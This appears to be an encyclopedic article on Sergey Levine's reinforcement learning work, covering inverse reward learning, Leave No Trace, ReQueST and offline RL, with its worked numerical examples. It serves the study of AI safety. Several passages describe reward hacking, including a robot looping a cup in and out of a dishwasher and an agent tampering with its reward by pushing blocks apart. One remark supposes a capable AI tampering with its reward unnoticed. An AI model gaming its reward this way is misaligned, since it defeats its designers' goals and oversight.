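# Sergey Levine on reinforcement learning, safe exploration and learning human objectives

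## Who Sergey Levine is and how reinforcement learning works

Sergey Levine is a computer scientist and professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. He applies it mainly to robots, and he also co-founded Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops general-purpose AI models for controlling them. His research relevant to AI safety includes methods for inferring a goal from human demonstrations, teaching robots to undo their own actions, asking people to judge imagined behaviour, and learning from recorded data without new trials. A student or colleague is the first author of most of the resulting papers, with Levine as a coauthor.

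Levine earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford University in 2009 and his doctorate there in 2014, and joined the Berkeley faculty in fall 2016, according to *Sergey Levine*, a RoboBusiness conference biography. He also did research at Google. In *Deep Learning for Robots*, a post he wrote as a Google research scientist, Levine (2016) judged that machines were still far from matching people even at grasping objects. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021), which he coauthored, lists him under both Google's robotics group and Berkeley. He helped found Physical Intelligence in 2024, and by October 2026 the company was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion with no revenue yet, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

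In early work, *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a single neural network of 92,000 parameters to turn a robot's camera images directly into motor torques, for tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle and placing a coat hanger on a rack.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup from the table to the dishwasher. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the positions of the robot, its arm and the cup. An *action* is something the robot can do in one time step, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. The *dynamics* determine how the state changes after an action, often with some chance involved, as when a wet cup slips. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state. The *reward function* scores what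 the robot does, and so defines the goal of training.

In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) combined these pieces in the standard way into a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a distribution over starting states, the reward function and a discount factor. The robot learns in a loop. It observes the current state, takes an action, and observes the next state and the reward. After some number of steps, the algorithm uses this record to adjust the policy, and the robot collects more experience.

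The aim is to maximise the expected *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by one more factor of γ for each step of delay. Say that each step of movement costs the robot 1 point, loading the cup earns 10, and γ is 0.9. If the robot moves twice and then loads the cup, its return is

−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9² × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

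Going round the far side of the table takes one more step, and the return falls to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58.

A *Q-function* estimates this quantity for every choice. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Each Q-value can be calculated from the next one. Loading the cup is worth 10. The move just before it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the move before that is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, the same figure as before. A real robot does not start out with these numbers, so in Q-learning a network estimates them. Training shrinks the difference between each estimate and the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

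Other algorithms adjust the policy directly by raising the probability of actions that turned out better than average. Too large an adjustment can ruin a working policy, so *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), by Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), limits how far each update can move the policy. In theory, every update then improves the policy, and their practical approximation tended to improve it too. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (GAE, 2015), by the same five researchers, introduced a less noisy way to estimate how much better than average an action was.

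TRPO has had a lasting influence, largely through a simpler successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described PPO as more efficient than TRPO but said it lost some of TRPO's theoretical robustness. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies TRPO's original bound to agents built on language models.

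### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

If training succeeds completely, an ordinary reinforcement learner always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The robot would always go straight to the dishwasher. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a randomness bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A number α, the *temperature*, sets the size of the bonus.

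Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derived the policy that maximises reward and entropy together. The probability of an action grows with the exponential of its Q-value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(s, a′)/α) over all actions a′.

The Q-values here also include the entropy bonuses of later steps. To keep those bonuses at zero, suppose the robot has a choice only at the start, between the straight route (6.2) and the detour (4.58). With α = 1, the robot is exp(1.62), or about five, times as likely to take the straight route as the detour, which gives probabilities of 83% and 17%. With α = 5, they are 58% and 42%. As α approaches zero, so does the probability of the detour, and the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

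A policy like this has practical advantages. In an example from Levine's tutorial, a four-legged robot's reward depends only on its speed. Standard training yields a robot that runs in some arbitrary direction, while the maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability, which makes it a better starting point for later, narrower tasks. The best-known algorithm of this family is Soft Actor-Critic. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, including Levine, designed it "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible" and found it very stable from one training run to the next (*Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018).

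The exponential can also be read as a probability. Levine gave each time step a yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", and set the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps this probability below one. He then asked which behaviour is likely, given that every step was optimal. If the dynamics involve no chance, a course of action becomes exponentially less probable as its total reward falls.

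The same calculation goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot can throw the cup at the dishwasher, with a 20% chance of landing it for 10 points and an 80% chance of smashing it for −10. The throw is worth −6 on average. But conditioning on success means assuming the robot will be lucky, and the formula then values the throw at log(0.2 × e¹⁰ + 0.8 × e⁻¹⁰), about 8.4. Carrying the cup is worth only 8 if we leave out the discount, so the robot would throw it. Levine fixes this by holding the dynamics fixed and letting the calculation change only the policy, which restores the ordinary average over outcomes.

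Inverse reinforcement learning, inferring a reward function from examples of good behaviour, relies heavily on this formula. If people always took the best action, one demonstration of the detour would rule out every reward function that favours the straight route, but human demonstrations are never that consistent. Under the maximum-entropy formula every action has some probability, so one can search for the reward function that makes the whole set of demonstrations most likely. If someone goes straight 83% of the time, that implies a gap of about 1.6 between the two Q-values at α = 1. Only the gap can be inferred, because adding the same constant to both values doesn't change the behaviour.

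Levine credited Brian Ziebart and colleagues with introducing the method in 2008. Its exact form takes a lot of computation, because every adjustment to the guessed reward requires solving the reinforcement learning problem again to see what behaviour that reward would produce. The method also assumes that people make large mistakes less often than small ones, so a person who takes the detour out of habit will look like someone who sees some value in it.

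### Three ways training can go wrong

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes several kinds of accident in machine learning, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example. John Schulman, TRPO's first author, co-wrote the paper. Three of the problems it describes recur throughout Levine's work, and the kitchen robot can run into all three.

The written reward can differ from what people want. In the cup example, the designer gives the robot 10 points whenever it puts a cup in the dishwasher. The robot can then take the cup out, which loses it 1 point, and put it back for another 10. Repeating this forever is worth about 48 points after discounting, compared with 10 for loading the cup once, so a sufficiently thorough learner will find the loop. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the stated or learned reward through behaviour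 the designer did not want. The office robot of Amodei and colleagues is rewarded when it sees no messes, so it switches off its vision or covers the messes up.

A reward can also cause harm by what it leaves out. If it covers only the cup, a robot that can save a step by knocking over a vase will probably do so, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could list and penalise every such disruption in advance. Levine complained in his 2018 tutorial that researchers usually treat the reward as given, although an application's success depends largely on whether the user can design a suitable one. Two ways to avoid writing the reward by hand are to infer it from demonstrations and to ask people to judge imagined behaviour.

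A robot that learns by trial and error can cause damage along the way. A penalty for broken cups teaches it to avoid breaking them only after it has broken some, and certain errors allow no second attempt. Amodei and colleagues called this problem *safe exploration* and gave the example of a robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A more mundane problem is that somebody has to pick up the cup and put it back on the table after each failed trial, unless the robot can learn to do so itself. Levine and colleagues had already taken a partial precaution in their work on camera images. During training, they ran only simpler controllers on the physical robot and trained the neural network to imitate them, so that a half-trained network never controlled the arm.

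Finally, the policy can meet situations absent from its data. A robot trained in one kitchen may behave badly in another with a glass table. *Distributional shift* is the gap between the situations and actions in the training data and those that the learned policy brings about. The policy can cause this shift itself, which Levine and colleagues illustrated with a 2011 result by Stéphane Ross and colleagues. Suppose a policy is trained to copy the correct action in a set of recorded states, and errs with probability ε in states like those. In a task of H steps, it has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step. One mistake can put the robot somewhere the data never covered, where ε no longer applies and errors may continue to the end of the task. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as H² × ε.

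If the robot instead gathers states by running its own policy, and someone labels the correct action in each, the bound on expected mistakes grows only as H × ε. For a task of 50 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this lowers the bound from 2.5 mistakes to 0.05, ignoring a constant in both bounds. But running an unfinished policy to collect this data is what makes exploration dangerous. Learning from fixed data avoids the dangerous trials but leaves the policy fully exposed to distributional shift.

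### The Berkeley safety grant

In October 2017 Levine received funding to study misspecified rewards as a safety problem. Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts totalling $1,450,016 for a four-year project led by Levine and Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who studies interaction between robots and people, according to its grant page, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. Levine and Dragan would each spend about 20% of their time on the project, with four graduate students assisting. Open Philanthropy also hoped to encourage leading researchers to take up AI safety and to build a pipeline for younger ones. It is now called Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

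Levine and Dragan's proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, is more explicit about long-term risk than most robotics papers. They argued that AI systems act by optimising a goal fixed in advance, and that the power of this optimisation both determines how intelligent the systems are and is the main source of concern about long-term safety. They thought it plausible that the number of ways to abuse a simple reward function increases exponentially with the complexity of the environment. They offered no proof of this, but concluded that experiments in simple settings may fail to show the problem, so researchers should look for its first signs in real robots.

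Some of the planned experiments would deliberately give a robot a flawed objective. For instance, a mobile robot might have to deliver a container of liquid when emptying the container first would make the trip easier but the delivery useless. In others, researchers would let robots run continuously and watch what happened. Levine and Dragan already had an example of odd behavior from an earlier grasping experiment, in which a robot came to pick up rubber erasers far more than anything else because it had found a successful way to grasp them early in training. Unlike reward hacking, this fault arose because the robot was choosing its own training data, so an early success skewed everything it collected afterwards.

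They also planned to study how well human oversight remains effective when a robot optimises a fixed reward, and to test possible remedies, including inverse reinforcement learning and estimates of the robot's own uncertainty. Levine had been publishing on inverse reinforcement learning since 2010.

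## 2016 to 2018: inferring rewards from demonstrations and learning to undo actions

Until about 2016, inverse reinforcement learning worked mainly on small problems or with rewards built from hand-picked features. Many methods also needed a model of the dynamics, which isn't available for a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) removed the need for hand-picked features and a dynamics model, and tested the method on a real robot.

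### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues worked with a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Following the maximum-entropy formula, they set the probability of a whole demonstration τ to

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) ÷ Z,

where c(τ) is the total cost of the demonstration and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over every possible course of action. Z is the hard part, because no one can list everything a robot arm might do. Finn and colleagues estimated it from the robot's own attempts. Each attempt counts in proportion to exp(−c) divided by the probability that the current policy would produce it, which corrects for the policy making some movements more often than others.

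The algorithm then improves the cost and the policy together. In each round, the robot makes a few attempts, and the algorithm lowers the cost of the demonstrations relative to that of the attempts, then adjusts the policy slightly to reduce the new cost. As the attempts come to resemble the demonstrations, they give a better estimate of Z. The cost was a neural network, which can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, so the researchers added two penalties. One penalizes sudden changes in cost during a movement, and the other penalizes increases in cost during a demonstration, on the assumption that a demonstrator makes steady progress.

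The test robot was a PR2, a two-armed research machine. People guided its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks, placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another. When the researchers wrote a cost function for the plate task themselves, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With guided cost learning it placed the plate every time, while an earlier method never succeeded. On pouring, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time and the earlier method 10%.

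Those figures are for the policy that the robot learned alongside the cost. When the researchers kept only the learned cost and trained a new policy on it, the robot still succeeded at the plate task every time, but its success rate at pouring fell to 34%. They concluded that for complex skills the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally, and noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That works for getting almonds into a cup, but not for recovering a description of the goal that still holds when circumstances change.

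### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Part of the difficulty is mathematical, and more demonstrations don't remove it. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a family of rewards that all lead to the same behaviour. Take any reward r, choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. Φ works rather like altitude: the robot earns points for climbing and loses them again on the way down. Over a long run all the added terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does. Engineers use this *reward shaping* deliberately, to give a learner earlier hints about where the goal lies.

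Shaping becomes a problem when an algorithm infers a shaped reward and someone reuses it elsewhere. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives a three-state example, shown here with larger numbers. A robot stands in the middle of a corridor, with a goal worth 10 on its right and a puddle worth −10 on its left, and it returns to the middle after visiting either one. Suppose there is no discount and Φ is 10 at the goal, −10 at the puddle and 0 in the middle. Pressing "right" in the middle then earns 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, and pressing "left" earns −10. The trip back from the goal earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and the trip back from the puddle also earns 0. Shaping has moved the reward from being at the goal to pressing "right", and a demonstrator who always goes right fits both versions equally well.

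If somebody now swaps the motors so that "right" drives the robot left, a reward that gives 10 for pressing "right" will send the robot into the puddle on every trip. A reward attached to places would make it press "left" instead. The first reward fails because its bonus is stored by action. A bonus recalculated from where the robot actually ended up would remain harmless. Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question.

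### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2018, trains a policy against a *discriminator*. The discriminator looks at one step of behaviour and estimates the probability that it came from the expert rather than from the policy:

D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a learned score and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action. Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 and the policy takes the action 20% of the time. Then D is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The policy's reward for the step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). In this example the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive reward makes the policy take the action more often. Once the policy takes it 60% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero.

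If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. That is a valid reward, but it only pays the robot for copying the expert's actions, and so it fails when the motors change. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score in two:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward term g depends only on the current state, so it cannot reward pressing "right". The shaping term h serves as Φ and accounts for whatever g cannot express. After training, one keeps g and discards h.

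In each round of training, the algorithm runs the policy and records its behaviour, trains the discriminator to tell these records from the demonstrations, recalculates the reward from the discriminator, and improves the policy on that reward. The robot experiments used TRPO for the last step. Fu and colleagues found that an earlier design by Finn, Levine and others, which scored whole runs instead of single steps, gave too noisy a signal. They also kept behaviour from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data, because a reward fitted only to the latest attempts may no longer penalise earlier mistakes.

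Their main theorem gives conditions under which a learned reward will transfer to any dynamics. The true reward and the learned one must both depend only on the state, and the learned one must produce the optimal policy in the training environment. That environment must also be *decomposable*, meaning that a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if some single state can lead to either of them in one step. A second theorem shows that only a state-only reward can transfer to all dynamics. The proof that AIRL finds the true reward, up to an added constant, also assumes deterministic dynamics.

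The corridor shows why decomposability matters. The robot alternates between the middle and one of the ends, so the middle is linked to neither end. Adding 8 points to the middle and subtracting 8 from each end leaves the total reward for each round trip unchanged. But with this altered reward, a later robot that could also stand still would earn 8 points a step by waiting in the middle, compared with an average of 5 for travelling to the goal and back. If the original robot had been able to stand still anywhere, all the states would have been linked and its behaviour would have ruled this reward out.

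All the experiments ran in simulation, and the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward rather than from people. In one experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The researchers then moved the wall to block the old route. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

In the other transfer test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, after which the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 and did not move forward. The learned reward evidently captured something about the goal that copying missed, though it was much less useful than the true reward.

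Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same between training and testing. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, state-only AIRL scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1839.8. The gap was much smaller on the intact ant, 1089.3 against 1238.6. A state-only reward cannot express everything people care about in an action, such as how much effort it takes.

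### How much behaviour reveals about a reward

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out which rewards fit a given maximum-entropy policy. For each way of assigning long-term values to the states, exactly one reward fits. One of AIRL's toy problems, for example, has 16 states and 4 actions, so a reward for every state-action pair consists of 64 numbers. The policy supplies only 48 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 16 numbers free, one per state, however many demonstrations there are. A state-only reward has just 16 unknowns, which is why AIRL's restriction to such rewards helps so much, and also why some behaviour fits no state-only reward.

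Cao and colleagues found that AIRL's decomposability condition is imprecise about the role of the choice of actions and, on some readings, insufficient. In an environment with only one action, from which any state can follow by chance, all the states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward because it never chooses. Their corrected version requires either deterministic dynamics or, in each state, at least as many sufficiently different actions as there are possible next states. Under that requirement, decomposability is necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant.

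This corrects AIRL's theory but doesn't make every application of it work. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cited several studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. They attributed this to unstable training and recommended using PPO to learn the reward and Soft Actor-Critic to train with it in the new environment. Their argument relies on a different condition, about the average movement between states under the optimal policy, which they showed almost always holds in large random environments. But real environments aren't random, and the one-action example can also satisfy this condition while leaving the reward unknown. Better training may well help, but it can't identify the reward when the demonstrations don't contain enough information to do so.

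Watching the same goal pursued under different conditions is a more promising remedy. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant, even if it depends on actions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to a finite number of demonstrations. Demonstrations from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics guarantee that the recovered reward transfers to any new dynamics, while those from one expert guarantee this only for small changes. In the corridor, that means watching someone operate the robot both before and after the motor swap.

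Even small changes can be expensive over a long task. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, considered an expert whose dynamics differ from the learner's and bounded the resulting loss of return by

γ × R ÷ (1 − γ)² × d,

where R is the largest possible size of a single reward and d measures the difference in dynamics. If an action leads somewhere else 1% of the time, d is 0.02. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the loss can reach 1.8, when the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 198, more than the highest possible return of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

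Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied AIRL to language models in *AIRL-S*. They treated the question and the reasoning so far as the state, and the next reasoning step as the action. The discriminator compared the model's current reasoning with solutions that had reached the correct answer, mostly the model's own, and so learned to score individual steps without human labels. Combined with a reward for correct final answers, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks from 48.9 to 57.5. Either reward alone did worse. The scores also helped to pick out good answers from other models. The results don't test AIRL's central claim, that its rewards still work when the effects of actions change, because the study left out the separate shaping term and because adding a sentence to a text always has the same effect on the text.

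### Leave No Trace

A better reward doesn't prevent a robot from breaking a plate during training. AIRL also needs many rounds of trial and error, and on a real robot a person may have to put things back after each round. In *Leave no Trace*, which also appeared at ICLR in 2018, Eysenbach, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2017) trained the robot to put things back itself. They reasoned that an action the robot can undo is usually safe to try.

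The method trains two policies. The *forward policy* receives the ordinary reward for the task, and the *reset policy* receives a reward for returning the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. They alternate, so the robot attempts the task, undoes what it did and tries again. Both policies learn from the same experience.

The reset policy also works as a safety check. Before the robot takes an action from the forward policy, the algorithm looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this value is roughly the probability that the robot could still return to the starting state. If the value falls below a threshold, the algorithm triggers an *early abort*, in which the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. The robot can venture further as the reset policy improves. A person or simulator restores the starting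 state (a *hard reset*) only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

A Q-function can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data, which is where a check matters most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained a group of Q-functions, usually 20, from different random starting points. Their estimates tend to disagree where there is little data. Suppose three of them estimate the chance of getting back at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.4. An optimistic rule aborts only if every estimate is below 0.4, so the robot continues. A rule based on the average also lets it continue, because the mean is 0.53. A pessimistic rule aborts if any estimate is below 0.4, so the 0.2 stops the robot.

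In a small gridworld, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently, and the two more cautious rules failed to solve the task at high thresholds. In the larger simulated tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but using a group of estimates helped. With a single Q-function, the robot failed to learn to push a puck and still needed many hard resets.

Early aborts reduced hard resets considerably. In the gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut them by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In the puck-pushing task, where the robot can knock the puck out of reach, the method learned a little more slowly than standard training but reached the same reward with half the hard resets. The "cliff cheetah", which learns to run along a cliff and can fall off, needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with standard training and ended with a substantially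 higher reward, probably because it spent less time stranded at the bottom. The gridworld figure is a median over ten runs. The puck and cheetah figures are medians over the runs that solved the task, which in most experiments was all five.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged three limits. They ran all their experiments in simulation, where the program can check exactly whether everything is back in place, while a real robot has to estimate that from noisy sensors. The method treats all hard resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. The robot also cannot learn to avoid a danger until that danger, or a similar one, has made a hard reset necessary. Levine later worked on this last problem in ReQueST, in which people judge imagined behaviour.

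Reversibility is also an imperfect stand-in for safety. The check protects only what the reset reward measures, so a robot that has broken a vase may still count as having returned to its starting state. The check can also block irreversible actions that people want. In one gridworld with two equally good goals, the reset policy kept the agent away from the goal it could not leave. This was intended, but the same rule would stop a kitchen robot from cracking an egg.

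### Reset-free learning on real robots

Levine and his colleagues later applied the idea to physical robots. In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a robotic hand on several related tasks at once, so that practising one task set up the next. For instance, if the hand dropped an object, it could practise picking it up. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, includes a forward and a backward policy much like those in Leave No Trace. The forward policy moves an object from one bin to another, and the backward policy moves it back. Training a policy to move objects, route cables or insert circuit-board components took 25 to 50 minutes on average.

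Its successor, HIL-SERL, gives people a larger role. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), including Levine, had an operator watch the robot and take over when it was about to fail. The robot learned from these corrections as well as from its own attempts. Within 1 to 2.5 hours of training, it reached near-perfect success rates on tasks such as inserting memory modules into a motherboard. On average, it succeeded twice as often as policies trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. An operator can stop the robot in a dangerous situation it has never encountered, which a learned abort cannot do reliably, but the operator has to be present while the robot trains.

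## 2019 to 2021: judging imagined behaviour and learning from fixed data

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". In this method, a person judges computer-generated examples of behaviour, including dangerous ones, before the agent carries out the task. A robot trained with Leave No Trace, by contrast, has to run into a danger, or something like it, before it can learn to avoid it. The paper appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2020. Siddharth Reddy, a Berkeley researcher, did the work during an internship at DeepMind, and his coauthors were Dragan, Levine, and DeepMind's Shane Legg and Jan Leike.

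### How ReQueST works

The algorithm starts with no information about the dynamics, the reward or which states are unsafe. The person can recognise good and unsafe behaviour, but their time is valuable, so the algorithm should query them as little as possible.

First, a random policy acts in the environment without supervision, and the algorithm trains a model on the results. This model predicts what follows each action and estimates the probability p(τ) of a sequence of behaviour τ. The algorithm then uses the model to compose imagined behaviour, and the person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks, four in the experiments, learns to predict these labels. The algorithm keeps composing behaviour for the person to label and retraining the networks until the person is happy with the predictions. The agent starts work only after that, using the environment model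 to look for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

Each label has a fixed reward, which in one experiment was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the networks give a step a 60% chance of being good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the agent has a reason to avoid it even though it is probably good.

The algorithm composes four kinds of behaviour for the person to label:

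- Behaviour on which the networks disagree most, because a label is likely to change their predictions.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If the person labels it neutral or unsafe, they have caught a case of reward hacking in advance.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states that ordinary data rarely contain.
- Behaviour as different as possible from anything the person has already labelled. This helps early on, when disagreement between the networks is a poor measure of uncertainty.

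A bizarre sequence of events might score well on any of these measures and still be impossible for a person to judge. ReQueST therefore looks for the behaviour that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the behaviour fits the kind of query and λ sets the importance of realism. Suppose one sequence has a J of 5 and a log-probability of −20, and another has a J of 4 and a log-probability of −2. With λ = 0, the algorithm chooses the first. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 3 and 3.8, so it chooses the more plausible one. In a car-racing video game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results by allowing only sequences that the environment model could produce. A looser limit worked better when the agent would later face situations unlike those in training.

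### The navigation test

The best-known result comes from a simple navigation task. During training, the agent started in one corner of a square, far from a trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to go round the trap to reach its goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. The two comparison methods used feedback only on behaviour that an agent had carried out in the training environment, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

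ReQueST also corrected an error in the reward model for this task. The first demonstrations showed neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right, so the model predicted that going past the goal would be even better. The queries with the highest predicted reward were in the far corner, and labelling them neutral fixed the error.

But this test was easier than it sounds, because Reddy and colleagues had written the dynamics by hand, set λ to 0, and made each query a single jump from the starting point to any position in the square. The algorithm could therefore query the trap directly, without having learned how the environment works. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods. The car-racing game was a fairer test of the full method, since ReQueST had to learn a model of the game from images.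 It still beat the comparison methods, mainly because their queries were repetitive and seldom showed the car leaving the road.

All these experiments used simulated users, with a program supplying the labels from the true reward. Labelling imagined behaviour is safe, but the random policy that gathers data for the environment model can still drive a real car off the road. Reddy and colleagues noted that one environment model can be reused for many later tasks, which spreads this risk across them, and suggested replacing the random policy with safe demonstrations by experts.

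### ReQueST with human feedback

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried that suggestion with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Legg and Leike were again coauthors, but Levine was not involved. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena. Twenty contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, which provided the data for the environment model. Contractors then spent another 10 person-hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good every moment was.

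In one version the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and the ReQueST falls were all the contractors' mistakes. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. But it became better at the task, eating all three apples while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

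In the other version, the agent could tamper with its reward, which depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task.

The richer feedback mattered a great deal. With the original three labels, the agent could barely eat one apple consistently, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed it eating one. The curves, however, rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one, and the researchers had to add a hand-written bonus for eating it.

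Rahtz and colleagues also questioned how widely the method would work. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, which leaves few near misses to learn from. The method also requires people to recognise danger, and a more capable AI system might tamper with its reward in ways that nobody notices.

### The case for learning from fixed data

ReQueST uses recorded behaviour to build a model of the environment, whereas offline reinforcement learning usually learns a policy directly from such records, with no new trials during training. In their 2020 tutorial, Levine and colleagues argued that this could let decision-making systems improve with more data, as image and speech recognition had done through supervised learning. They also argued that anyone with a large enough dataset could use it to train a policy for the goal they care about.

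Their examples include medicine, where it would be unacceptable to let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already have records of past treatments. They also describe a cooking robot that has recordings of making one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It might be able to make a soup with onions and carrots without further practice.

To do better than the behaviour recorded in its data, a policy has to act differently, and the algorithm has to estimate what would happen if it did. One way distributional shift makes those estimates unreliable is that the finished policy can reach unfamiliar states and keep making mistakes there. A policy that copies an expert has the same problem, and the bound on its error grows with H², where H is the length of the task, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

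The second problem arises during training, because Q-learning evaluates actions that are not in the data. Suppose the data for some state include two actions, worth 5 and 4. A third action, absent from the data, is worth 0, but the network estimates it at 9. Q-learning uses the highest estimate, so it values the state at 9. If the move leading there has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9, the algorithm values that move at −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, when the value based on the best recorded action is 3.5. The move before that, also with a reward of −1, is valued at 5.39 instead of 2.15. The error has spread to actions that are in the data, and the resulting policy will head for a state where it picks the worthless action.

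An agent learning from fixed data cannot try the action, find that it earns no reward and correct the estimate. Because the algorithm always chooses the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained Soft Actor-Critic on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated two-legged runner. The learned Q-values were very large and positive while the actual returns were negative, and enlarging the dataset did not fix this.

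### BEAR

Their remedy, BEAR, which Levine coauthored, restricts the policy to actions that have a reasonable chance of appearing in the data, but lets it choose freely among them. Earlier methods had tended to keep the policy close to the recorded frequencies as well, which can be needlessly strict. If the data contain the action worth 5 only 10% of the time and the action worth 4 the other 90%, copying those frequencies yields 4.1 on average. BEAR can choose the better action every time without relying on the false estimate of 9.

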